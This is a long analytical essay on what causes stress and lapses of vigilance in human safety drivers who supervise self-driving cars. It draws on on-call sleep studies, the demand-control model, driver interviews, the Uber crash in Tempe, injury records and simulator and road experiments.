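Uncertainty about whether an event will happen, measured as entropy, is 1 bit when the event's probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 bits when it is 0.001. A driver with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a takeover is almost certain that none will come. If stress depended only on uncertainty, that driver should be nearly as calm as a passenger. The experiment can't confirm this directly, because the chance of a shock never went below 10%.

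But p depends on the period the driver has in mind. The chance of a takeover may be tiny in the next minute but substantial over the rest of the shift. The table shows both chances for takeovers that come at random.

| Average hours between takeovers | Chance of one in the next minute | Uncertainty about the minute (bits) | Chance of at least one in a six-hour shift | Uncertainty about the shift (bits) |
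|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.07 | 95% | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0.02 | 49% | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.04% | 0.005 | 14% | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.004% | 0.0007 | 1.5% | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0001 | 0.15% | 0.02 |

As takeovers become rarer, uncertainty about whether one will happen in the next minute falls steadily. Uncertainty about whether one will happen during the shift rises at first, because a driver who has a takeover every two hours can be almost sure of having one that day. It peaks when about half of all shifts contain a takeover, then falls. With one takeover in 40 hours, a driver has a 53% chance of at least one in a working week of five shifts, so uncertainty about the week is near its peak.

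Participants in the shock experiment made a new guess every few seconds, so we can't tell from their results over what period uncertainty matters to someone on a long watch. A driver presumably thinks about the whole shift when dreading work at breakfast, but about the next few seconds when approaching a junction. Whatever the period, uncertainty is very low once takeovers are rare enough.

Defenders of the account can reply that a crash is much worse than a shock, and that stress may depend on how widely the possible harm varies, not on the odds alone. If the harm is L when the event happens and zero when it doesn't, its standard deviation is L√(p(1 − p)), which is L/2 when p is 0.5 and about L/32 when p is 0.001. On this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event 16 times as bad as a shock is as stressful as a 50% chance of the shock, and killing a pedestrian is certainly more than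 16 times as bad as a brief pain in the hand.

The reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. In the rock-and-snake game, each person received shocks of the same strength throughout. Grillon and colleagues compared only two unpleasant events, which differed in kind as well as severity. Most takeovers also carry no risk of death. If one in a hundred would end in a serious crash without quick action, a driver who has a takeover every 40 hours would face that danger about once every 4,000 hours, or every two and a half years at 30 hours a week. However severe such a rare danger is, it can worry drivers only if they still think about it, and those who have never seen a serious failure may not.

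### Nights on call

People who work on call wait for calls they can't predict, sometimes for years. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners' Sleep* (2019) estimates that 17% to 25% of workers in Australia, the United States and Europe are sometimes on call, and reports that their sleep suffers even when no call comes. Researchers have suggested that workers sleep worse because they don't know whether or when a call will come, wonder what they will have to do, and fear missing it. A back-up driver could have all of these worries.

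In 1988, Torsvall and Åkerstedt recorded the brain activity and heartbeats of five ships' engineers as they slept. On some nights the engineers were on call and an alarm could summon them to deal with a fault, and on others they were off duty. Nicol and Botterill (2004), in *On-call work and health*, report that the engineers had less deep sleep, less rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and a higher heart rate when they were on call. Many of these differences appeared before any alarm had sounded, and Torsvall and Åkerstedt attributed them to apprehension about being woken.

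This is good evidence that waiting alone can affect the body, but it comes from only five people. Larger studies often can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of being woken. Soon's *Does Being On Call Cost You Sleep Even When Nobody Calls?* (2026) points out that none of the eight studies in the most cited review on the subject distinguished nights with calls from nights without.

Doctors' accounts fit the idea too. In one study that Nicol and Botterill describe, 44 British family doctors kept diaries for two days. They were more tense and frustrated when on call, and their main complaint was the uncertainty of their hours. In national surveys in 1987 and 1990, family doctors ranked night calls among their two worst sources of stress. By 1998, after doctors had formed co-operatives to share night calls, these had dropped to twelfth out of 14. But the co-operatives gave doctors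 more choice about how they covered the nights and relieved some of them of calls, so the drop doesn't show that uncertainty had been the problem.

*Uncertain call likelihood negatively affects sleep and next day cognitive performance* (Sprajcer, Jay and colleagues, 2018) tested uncertainty more directly in a sleep laboratory in Adelaide. Researchers told participants on one night that they would definitely get a call, and on another that they might. They called only at the end of the participants' eight hours in bed, so no call disturbed their sleep on either night. When a call was only possible, participants got less non-REM sleep and did worse the next day on a ten-minute vigilance test. The Australian Research Council's *Sleeping 'on-call'—or not* reports more generally that people slept and performed worse when they didn't know how likely a call was than when they were certain either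 way.

But participants felt most anxious before bed when a call was certain. The safety-signal account predicts the opposite for stress, though it fits the sleep and performance results well. Sprajcer and colleagues suggest that how anxious people say they feel may have little to do with how they sleep on call.

Bodily measures don't support the prediction either. Vincent, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Overnight heart rate variability and next day cortisol response*, examined this experiment and two related ones, with 72 men in all, and found that being on call had few effects on heart rhythm or the stress hormone cortisol. The main exception for heart rhythm was that heart-rate variability, which often falls under stress, dropped when a call was certain.

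One related experiment may be a more useful comparison for silent failures. *Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?* (Sprajcer, Jay and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers played participants a loud alarm and a quiet one, and told them that some earlier participants had slept through the quiet one. According to the Australian Research Council, people slept worse when they thought they were likely to miss the alarm. They worried about failing to notice the event as well as about when it would come, and a driver might worry about a silent failure in the same way.

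Across the three experiments, naturally anxious people coped with being on call about as well as calmer people. This is weak evidence that temperament doesn't matter, because the researchers had excluded anyone with severe anxiety. The participants were also all healthy men aged 20 to 35. A smaller pilot study, *The Intention to React to Sounds Induces Sleep Disturbances* (2022), supports the general finding. People slept less efficiently and woke more often after being told they were on call, whether or not the researchers played sounds.

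On-call work is an imperfect comparison for back-up driving. On-call workers are trying to rest, so apprehension harms them by disrupting their sleep, but drivers are supposed to be alert, and a little apprehension might even help them. On-call workers can also rely on a phone or an alarm to alert them, and they usually have at least a few minutes to get started. A driver has to notice a silent failure without help and respond within seconds, which should make the waiting harder.

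Calls are also more likely than takeovers will be in a mature system. If a car fails once every 40 hours on average, its driver has an 18% chance of at least one takeover in eight hours at the wheel. A worker with the same chance of a call might well say "I may get called". If the car fails once every 4,000 hours, the chance is 0.2%, and none of the on-call experiments tested a chance that low.

Finally, people can be on call even at home, whereas a back-up driver's exposure ends when the car is parked and, in a sense, whenever the driver switches to manual control, since no automation is then running that could fail. Drivers who get a break every hour therefore have regular safe periods, unlike the rats that received shocks without warning. If the safety-signal account is right, their anxiety should drop soon after a break begins and return when they switch the automation back on. Passive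 fatigue should take longer to lift, so measurements before, during and after breaks could help show whether a driver is suffering from anxiety or passive fatigue.

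## The view that working conditions cause the strain

On the working-conditions account, much of a safety driver's strain comes from how companies and the law have arranged the job. Drivers are held responsible for a car that they did not program and mostly do not steer. Many work alone, some can lose their jobs over an accident, and their employer's instructions on when to step in may conflict with their own sense of danger. Anxiety that lifts during a break need not come from the road, because a driver who parks the car may also be relieved that, for the next 20 minutes, nothing can happen that an employer or a court would blame on them.

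Supporters of this account can accept that watching is tiring, dull or worrying, but they would say that the same work could be bearable under one employer and miserable under another. If so, a company could reduce its drivers' stress without changing the software. Better software might not reduce stress if the company responded by lengthening shifts, cutting crews or punishing lapses more harshly.

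This view applies mostly to paid drivers. People who supervise their own cars may be legally responsible for a crash, but they have no manager or shift, and they can switch the system off whenever they like.

### Demands and control

The best-known theory of how a job's design causes stress is the demand-control model, which Robert Karasek proposed in 1979. Demands are how hard and how fast people have to work. Control, which Karasek called decision latitude, is how much say they have over the work and how much it lets them use and develop their skills. The model predicts the most strain when demands are high and control is low, as on a fast assembly line. It predicts less strain for a surgeon, who may face equally high demands but makes many more of the decisions.

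A safety driver can take over from the software at any moment, which is more power than most workers have over their machines. But the driver usually has no say in the route, the software version or the length of the shift. The work also develops few skills. One of the Chinese drivers told Chu and colleagues, "You can't learn anything just by staring at this car every day."

The job's demands are harder to judge, because the answer depends on which of the earlier explanations is right. If constant checking is hard work, safety driving combines high demands with low control and should cause a lot of strain. If drivers have too little to do, safety driving is what Karasek called a passive job, in which people gradually lose skills and initiative but suffer less strain. The demand-control model therefore can't replace the overload and underload accounts, because applying it requires one of them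 to establish how demanding the job is.

Researchers also disagree about how demands and control combine. In the stronger version of the model, control protects people from the effects of high demands, so a company could give drivers more control over their work without making monitoring less demanding. In the weaker version, high demands and low control cause harm separately, so more control would help, but monitoring would be just as tiring. Later research has supported the weaker version more consistently. Much of that research relies on workers' ratings of their own jobs, and people who are already unhappy may rate the same job as more demanding and report less control over it.

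Later versions of the model added a third factor, support from colleagues and managers, because isolated workers seemed to cope worse. This factor is relevant to the Chinese drivers who worked alone. Others shared the car with engineers, who taught them about the system and sometimes how to fix minor faults. Drivers also enjoyed comparing problems with one another. Support from managers was less reliable, and one driver avoided asking a team leader simple questions for fear of seeming incompetent.

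A second person in a test car could make the shift more pleasant, but each might assume that the other is watching, much as the monitoring pilots in the airline study may have left the flight to their colleagues.

### What the Chinese drivers reported

Chu and colleagues interviewed their 26 drivers online for about an hour each between March and July 2022. The drivers had done the job for six months to five and a half years, and nine had left it. Only two of the 26 were women. The group averaged nearly seven years of professional driving, including their time as safety drivers, so they had far more experience than the students in most of the simulator studies.

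Twenty-four of the drivers said that supervising takes more attention than driving. Few said that their attention slipped, even over long periods, and some said it increased. One driver reported that their focus improved on long drives. Another said, "The more time you spend driving, the more tense you become."

A driver can become tenser without becoming more focused on the road, though the researchers present both remarks as evidence of rising attention. The second remark is the only one in the paper that describes tension growing over time, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is common. A third driver called the work "very brain-intensive" and felt very tired by the end of the day, which fits the overload account at least as well as this one.

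Chu and colleagues suggest several reasons why these drivers reported no loss of attention, although people in laboratory studies often show one. Their stints at the wheel were short. They drove on city streets, which are less monotonous than the roads in most simulators. Their safety and jobs depended on the car. Their companies also expected them to assess the road in parallel with the software, so relying on the car to do some of the watching would have been negligent.

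The short stints are probably the weakest of these reasons, because even an hour is long enough for the full vigilance decrement. The risk to drivers' safety and jobs is more persuasive. But the researchers warn that drivers may have held back from speaking critically or admitting lapses because the work is sensitive.

Drivers who hid their lapses would make their attention look better than it was, and those who held back criticism of their employers would do the same for their working conditions. The complaints about conditions are somewhat easier to believe than the claims about attention, because drivers had less to gain from complaining. The nine who had left the job had less reason to be careful than the 17 still in it, but the paper does not compare the two groups' answers.

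Several of the drivers' complaints had little to do with watching. Other motorists braked in front of the test cars out of curiosity, and taxi drivers bullied one driver after news reports that self-driving cars would take their jobs. Another driver repeatedly reported a fault at one intersection and felt ignored when it continued. Engineers told a third driver, who prayed every morning to come home safely, that they had fixed a problem, but the car then nearly hit an obstacle.

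Many drivers also worried about their future. One wanted the technology to improve enough to make the job easier, but not so much that the company no longer needed drivers. Better software could therefore make the work less stressful but increase drivers' worry about losing their jobs.

The same driver had worked for two companies. At the first, the cars often braked abruptly, and the driver finished work in a bad mood. At the second, the cars were smoother and the driver felt much better. It is hard to separate the effects of working conditions from those of the technology in interviews like this one, because the driver had changed both employer and car.

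### Orders to wait

The Chinese companies' conflicting instructions on when to take over reflected their priorities. According to Chu and colleagues, companies that prioritized testing efficiency and good takeover data tended to raise the threshold for a takeover, while those that prioritized safety lowered it.

Most drivers followed their company's policy in ordinary traffic, but said they forgot about it and acted on instinct when they felt in danger. In a risky situation, 21 of the 26 preferred to take control even if the car might be making the right decision. An order to wait may therefore have little influence once a driver is frightened. It matters more in the preceding seconds, when the driver is still deciding whether anything is wrong and the car, at 45 miles per hour, is covering about 20 metres a second.

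The ideal-observer model described earlier helps explain why these instructions could be stressful. When drivers are told to hold back, a needless takeover has worse consequences for them, so they need stronger evidence before acting. If they are also penalized for accidents, a miss has worse consequences too, which means they should act on weaker evidence. Drivers whose company imposes both have to choose between two different thresholds in a second or two.

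Tesla's test drivers have described a similar policy. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* reports on interviews with three engineers and nine current and former drivers in Project Rodeo, a test programme. The programme's "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and stepped in only to prevent a collision. None of the interviewees had been in a crash involving the software.

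Most of the drivers interviewed spoke anonymously, and drivers who talk to reporters may be unhappier than those who don't. The stress in the article's title is also the writer's impression, not a measurement. Project Rodeo would have been a good place to measure stress, because another of its teams drove by hand, followed the rules of the road and used no driver assistance. The teams had the same employer, so a difference in stress between them could not come from working for different companies. It could still come from either the automation or the order to wait. Separating those two causes would require a third team that supervised the software but could step in as early as it liked.

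### Who takes the blame

When Chu and colleagues interviewed safety drivers, Chinese traffic law held the drivers responsible even for violations that the automation alone had caused. One driver's company paid some compensation for traffic citations, but it could not restore the points drivers lost from their licences. A bad record could also make it harder to get other driving work, and many of these drivers had few other ways to earn a living.

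Eight of the 26 drivers said their employer could also punish or dismiss them for an accident, and accident rate was the most important measure of a driver's performance. One company had a zero-tolerance policy, on the grounds that it hired safety drivers to ensure safety. Another held experienced drivers responsible for accidents by the people they had trained. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

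Some companies accepted more of the responsibility if the automation was on at the time of a crash, which gives drivers a reason not to take over when a crash looks unavoidable. One driver said that a driver who takes over just before a collision may share responsibility for causing it, but that not taking over means failing to do the job. Several drivers said they would take over anyway. That may well be true, but few people would tell an interviewer that they would let a car crash to protect their record.

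In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of arrangement, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology. Elish adds that this can happen by accident as well as by design.

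One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room gave them no direct reading of a crucial water level, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that began the chain of failures. Early news coverage blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation when designers and managers had shaped what the operators could see and do.

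The moral crumple zone is a theory about blame after an accident, and Elish does not measure anyone's stress. The theory helps to explain stress only if drivers expect to be blamed and worry about it during ordinary shifts. The Chinese drivers' complaints suggest that some of them did expect to be blamed, but it is harder to tell how much they thought about it on a quiet road.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

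Elish's article opens with the best-known accident involving a safety driver. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

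Uber previously put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 the company gave both tasks to the person at the wheel, who took simpler notes on a newly installed tablet. This change allowed Uber to run more cars. The operator in the Tempe crash had started training as a note-taker and switched to the solo role that October. Solo operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, watch the road and the car, and look away now and then to use the tablet.

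The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, the system did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber was worried that the car would brake violently for false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car gave the operator no alert during that second. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

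The operator was looking down for most of this time. She had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it was streaming a television show. She looked towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look lasted about five seconds, during which the car travelled roughly 100 metres. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

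The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

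Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The operator's fault and the company's

An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death. The NTSB estimated that they would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Investigators ruled out fatigue, and the operator had been on public roads for only 39 minutes. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation on, her training had covered jaywalking pedestrians, and under Uber's rules she could be fired for using a phone at the wheel.

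Her lapse also did not happen while she was trying to pay attention. She put the phone in the console before the drive began. She later told investigators that the phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no such use. Working alone did not force her to watch a show, though it may have made it easier to do so unnoticed.

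Uber arguably should have expected some operators to behave this way and had the means to find out. From April 2017 to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, fired nine and retrained the rest. Yet managers seldom watched the footage from the cameras inside the cars, usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's footage. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

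Eighteen operators is about 7% of the 254 working in Tempe at the time of the crash, but the true share of rule-breakers could have been much higher or lower. Staff had turned over, the 18 may not all have worked in Tempe, and such infrequent checks would have missed many rule-breakers.

Uber had removed other safeguards. It had taken the second person out of the car, and it had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

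Both cases are strong, and they are compatible, because either a more attentive operator or a more careful company could have prevented the crash. Uber's instructions might have been a problem even for an attentive operator, because the company expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the system misclassified something. The NTSB calculated that a driver who came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before the impact had to be braking fully within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. Waiting one second to see what the car would do would have left 0.9 seconds to react.

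The moral crumple zone therefore fits the Tempe crash only in part, because the operator had limited control over the software but could stop the car. The idea fits the legal outcome better, because prosecutors charged the operator but nobody who had designed the braking delay or cut the crew. Her guilty plea doesn't show how much blame she deserved, since people accept plea deals partly to avoid the risk of a trial.

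The Tempe crash is also weaker evidence about stress than its fame suggests. The NTSB's findings don't indicate that the operator was under strain. She was watching television at 45 miles per hour, which suggests she had stopped expecting trouble, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Uber's working conditions help explain why nobody corrected the habit, but that concerns vigilance rather than stress. Her prosecution may have made other safety drivers more anxious about being blamed, but it may equally have made them put their phones away.

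### Injuries and a lawsuit

More recent evidence shows that a test car can hurt its driver without crashing. TechCrunch, a technology news site, examined records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. According to SlashGear, the records showed at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. One Waymo driver missed 175 days of work after a car detected children in its path and braked hard.

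According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025. In at least two of those incidents, the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described cars braking for nonexistent debris and sometimes stopping abruptly when the whole automated system shut down. In July 2026, Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard.

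Waymo responded that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars had driven with human operators. Zoox said that it took injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking was sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. The mileage shows that injuries are rare, but neither company gave the distance driven in 2024 and 2025 alone, so these figures can't provide an injury rate for those years. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* adds that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, tested in more cities and drove more miles, so the increase doesn't show that the cars became rougher.

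The records cover physical harm and include no measure of stress, but they do show a source of strain that takeover counts would miss. When a car brakes hard for debris that isn't there, the driver doesn't have to step in, so by some measures the car has performed perfectly. The driver can neither foresee nor prevent the jolt, which makes it more like the shocks in the safety-signal experiments than most takeovers are. If engineers made a car more cautious so that it missed fewer hazards, takeovers could become rarer while jolts became more common.

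Allegations about staffing have also continued since Tempe. Campbell (2026), in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, reports on a lawsuit accusing Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis. SlashGear mentions a former Tesla employee who called testing in Texas dangerous and complained of poor oversight, collisions and unready software.

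A fired manager may know a great deal about how the company used its operators, but also has reason to present it in the worst light. Staff rosters would be better evidence than either side's account, because they would show how long operators worked and how many cars each had to oversee. But long hours or many cars per operator would show only that the job was demanding. Finding out how much strain it caused would require asking the operators.

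### Stress without an employer

The simulator studies are the main evidence against the view that working conditions cause most of the strain. In the experiments by Greenlee, Saxby, Scanlon and their colleagues, distress rose during the drive even though participants could not be fired, lose licence points or be prosecuted. Some of the distress must therefore come from keeping watch, or from spending an hour in a dull laboratory.

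A supporter of the account could reply that these studies measure how people feel after one session, whereas working conditions determine how they feel after a year. The British family doctors mentioned earlier are better evidence for the account. They ranked night calls much lower as a source of stress after they formed co-operatives. They still could not predict when a patient would call, so having fewer calls and more choice about covering nights may have helped.

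A company could test this account without changing its cars. In randomly chosen weeks, it would promise drivers that nobody would question a needless takeover or punish them for an accident the automation caused. In the other weeks, its usual rules would apply. Outside researchers would measure distress before and after each shift and keep individual answers from managers, which should reduce the self-censorship that worried Chu and colleagues. If working conditions cause much of the strain, distress should be lower in the weeks with the promise, even though the software would fail just as often.

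## Does stress rise or fall as takeovers become rarer?

The answer differs between the five explanations, and for most of them it also depends on whether drivers can foresee takeovers. In the table below, "frequent" means roughly one takeover an hour or more, and "rare" means one every several days or weeks of driving. "Predictable" means that a reliable sign precedes every takeover, so the driver is safe whenever there is no sign.

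| Explanation | Frequent, predictable | Frequent, unpredictable | Rare, predictable | Rare, unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching is hard work | Vigilance holds up; little stress between warnings | Vigilance falls during each stint; high stress | Vigilance holds up; low stress | Vigilance falls during each stint; high stress |
| The driver has too little to do | Good vigilance; low stress | Good vigilance; low stress | Drowsy and slow to respond to warnings; bored | Drowsy and likely to miss failures; bored and struggling to stay awake |
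| Drivers stop expecting failures | Good vigilance; some stress | Good vigilance; some stress | Good vigilance once warned; low stress | Many missed failures; low stress |
| Drivers don't know when a takeover will come | Ready when warned; brief stress | Only partly ready; high stress | Ready when warned; low stress | Only partly ready; high stress, at least until takeovers are extremely rare |
| Working conditions cause the strain | Both depend on hours, crew and rules | The same, but worse if drivers take the blame for misses | Both depend on hours, crew and rules | The same, but worse if drivers take the blame for misses |

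Better software moves a driver from frequent, unpredictable takeovers to rare, unpredictable ones, so the comparison between those two columns matters most.

### Two hours without a failure

*Driver Psychology during Automated Platooning* (Heikoop, 2017) describes an experiment in which the automation never failed. In a driving simulator, 22 people sat through three runs of 40 minutes. Their car was third in a platoon of five automated cars travelling close together at 120 kilometres per hour. They were told that a critical situation might occur and that they would have to intervene. No critical situation occurred, and the simulator would not have let them intervene if one had.

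The three runs differed in what people did while they waited. In one, they only monitored the road. In another, they also pressed a button whenever they saw a red car. In the third, they could read, eat or sleep, as long as they felt able to intervene. The chance of a failure was the same in all three, so it can't explain any difference in stress.

People reported less distress in the free run, when they could do as they liked, than when they only monitored the road. They worried most when monitoring was their only task. Looking for red cars reduced the worry, but that run was still more distressing than the free run. Having something to do was not enough to remove the distress, which suggests that some of it came from the duty to watch, as the overload account predicts. But the free run may also have been less distressing because eating a sandwich or using a phone is more pleasant than looking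 for red cars. Half the participants looked for red cars during at least part of the free run, and some said they did so to stay attentive.

Participants who were asked to spot red cars caught about 95% of them, with no substantial decline over the 40 minutes. But red cars are easy to see, and each run had 70 of them. A silent failure gives the driver a much weaker signal and may not happen for weeks.

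Average heart rate fell from 72.5 beats per minute in the first run to 67.8 in the third. Heikoop suggests that the drop may only be an effect of sitting still. Heart rate also falls during long manual drives, so the drop does not establish that people relaxed as they learned that nothing was going to happen.

### Nine drivers on a British motorway

Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues ran a similar experiment on real roads in March 2016, reported in *Acclimatizing to automation*. Nine employees of a large car company each supervised a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, for two motorway drives of about 32 minutes each. They had advanced driver training and experience with driver assistance, but had never used Autopilot. They followed a lead car, and a professional safety driver sat beside them.

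The nine participants found the work easy. Their workload scores averaged 21% of the maximum for the first drive and 16% for the second. Average distress was 0.38 standard deviations above its pre-experiment level after the first drive and 0.34 below it after the second. Distress was lower after the second drive than after the first for all nine participants.

The drivers took control 13 times in about nine and a half hours, or once every 43 minutes. Six of these takeovers happened because Autopilot failed to anticipate traffic merging in front of it. Heikoop and colleagues concluded that the driving was neither demanding nor stressful, even though takeovers were frequent and mostly unpredictable. If the main cause of stress is not knowing when a takeover will come, these drivers should have found the driving stressful.

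The researchers did no statistical tests, because nine drivers were too few, but they published each driver's scores, which allow a rough comparison. On the first drive, the three drivers who took over twice ended with distress averaging 1.25 standard deviations above their starting level. The average was 0.15 above for the three who took over once and 0.27 below for the three who never did. On the second drive, the four who took over once averaged 0.12 above, and the five who never did averaged 0.72 below.

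This fits the idea that takeovers themselves cause distress, so that fewer takeovers would mean less of it. But it is weak evidence, because one very distressed driver accounts for much of the first result, although the group with two takeovers still has the highest average without that person. Distress could also lead to takeovers, since a tense driver may be quicker to take over. Two of the takeovers happened because the driver didn't trust Autopilot to perform correctly.

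The motorway drivers were more engaged than the people in Heikoop's simulator experiments, and less distressed and worried. Real danger may have kept them engaged, but it probably didn't make them calmer. Their training and the professional sitting next to them better explain that. Because the people and the setting both differed, the comparison can't show that simulators exaggerate distress.

Other road studies have also found little sign of strain. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, cite a 2021 study by Lohani and colleagues in which partial automation made no difference to heart rate or its variability. In a 2022 study by Weaver and colleagues, partial automation had no significant effect on heart rate, skin conductance or mind-wandering. People's own reports are more positive. In a 2022 study by Cooley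 and colleagues, first-time users said that a Tesla driving itself on a quiet freeway was less stressful than driving by hand, and that they felt less anxious.

The self-reports and the bodily measures may not conflict. In the shock experiment by Grillon and colleagues, people reported a difference in anxiety that did not show up in their heart rate or skin conductance. But first-time users' reports may also have reflected how impressed they were by a new car.

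### What a buzzer on the arm can show

The stress results would be more informative if the same studies had measured how well drivers noticed real failures. Road studies usually measure responses to something safer. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues recorded response times to a detection task while people drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. Performance declined over eight consecutive periods, and more so with automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, and the researchers attribute this to differences in the cars' displays and controls.

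This 2023 result shows that the steeper decline under automation, which Greenlee and colleagues found in a simulator, can occur on real roads too. It also shows that two cars at the same automation level can place different demands on the driver.

Biondi and colleagues interpret the decline in performance as a loss of vigilance, but slower responses could also mean that a driver is paying more attention to the road. Strayer and colleagues, who include two of Biondi's co-authors, used a task of this kind in which a device on the forearm vibrated every three to five seconds. They follow the usual rule that people respond more slowly, and miss more vibrations, when driving takes up more of their attention. Both interpretations are reasonable, and response times alone aren't enough to choose between them.

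Eddine and colleagues cite a study by Morando and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving by hand and 64% with automation on. Vasta and Biondi's 2025 review, *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, also finds that drivers look away from the road more often and do more activities unrelated to driving with partial automation. These results make it harder to argue that drivers respond slowly because they are absorbed in the road. But glances are a poor guide to stress, because a driver who looks away may be bored, confident or checking a mirror.

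### Six to eight weeks with the same car

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, but Strayer and colleagues followed 30 people for six to eight weeks. None had used a Level 2 car before, and all commuted at least 40 minutes a day by highway. They were tested in a borrowed car, drove it to work for several weeks, and were then tested again. Cameras recorded the commutes, and participants filled in a survey every two weeks.

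In the first test, responses to the vibrating device suggested that drivers paid more attention to the road with automation on than when driving by hand. After several weeks, attention under automation had fallen significantly on the simpler of the two test highways. Recordings of brain activity gave no evidence that automation reduced attention or workload. In the commuting videos, the car gave more warnings over time, which the researchers interpret as a sign that drivers had begun to monitor the car less strictly.

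Participants said that the automation made driving less stressful, and this benefit grew over the weeks. They also became more comfortable letting their minds wander. So reported stress and at least some measures of vigilance fell together, as they would if drivers came to expect fewer failures.

The study did not make takeovers rarer, however, and the participants may have become calmer just from getting used to the car. Similarly, if safety drivers are measured before and after a software improvement, their stress might fall simply because they have spent another two months in the job. A fair test needs a second group of drivers whose software stays the same.

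The commuters also chose when to use the automation. They used it more than 70% of the time, but less often when driving was demanding. Someone who switches the system off at a difficult junction will remember automated driving as relaxing, but a safety driver usually has to leave it on.

Strayer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by forbidding automation on some days. Automation did not increase fatigue or fidgeting compared with driving on those days. Texting and other phone use rose over the weeks, even on days when automation was forbidden. The drivers may have been growing used to the car or the cameras, whether or not the car was steering itself.

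Heikoop and colleagues describe a longer but much smaller study, published in 2017, in which the researcher Mica Endsley drove a Tesla for six months and kept a record. Endsley's workload ratings fell from about 1.3 out of 5 in the first two months to 1.0 in the next two, and trust in the car rose. Endsley also had lapses of attention and was sometimes confused about which mode the car was in. One person's diary can't establish a trend, but it is consistent with the commuters' surveys.

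### Two Tesla systems, two kinds of driver

Owners who have used both a mature system and an unfinished one offer a more direct comparison. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users between February and June 2022. All had Autopilot, which Tesla designed for highways, and 82% also had FSD Beta, a test version of its software for other roads. On average they had used Autopilot for more than two years and FSD Beta for eight months.

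Thirty-three people said Autopilot made driving less stressful, while 19 said FSD Beta made it more stressful. Similarly, 73 said Autopilot reduced their workload, while 25 said FSD Beta increased it. One owner said of FSD Beta, "when I turn it on, it adds more stress". Others compared supervising it to babysitting or sitting beside a learner driver.

Vigilance seems to have changed in the opposite direction. Forty-six people described becoming complacent with Autopilot, and 15 described mind-wandering or sleeping at the wheel. One claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up. Thirty-one said they were better prepared to take over with FSD Beta because they expected to have to.

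These interviews are the best evidence that frequent, unpredictable failures are stressful and that stress falls when a system seldom fails. One owner counted 43 takeovers on an 11-mile round trip to work, or about four a mile. The driver of the partially automated vehicle mentioned earlier had to take over only once every 150 to 250 miles.

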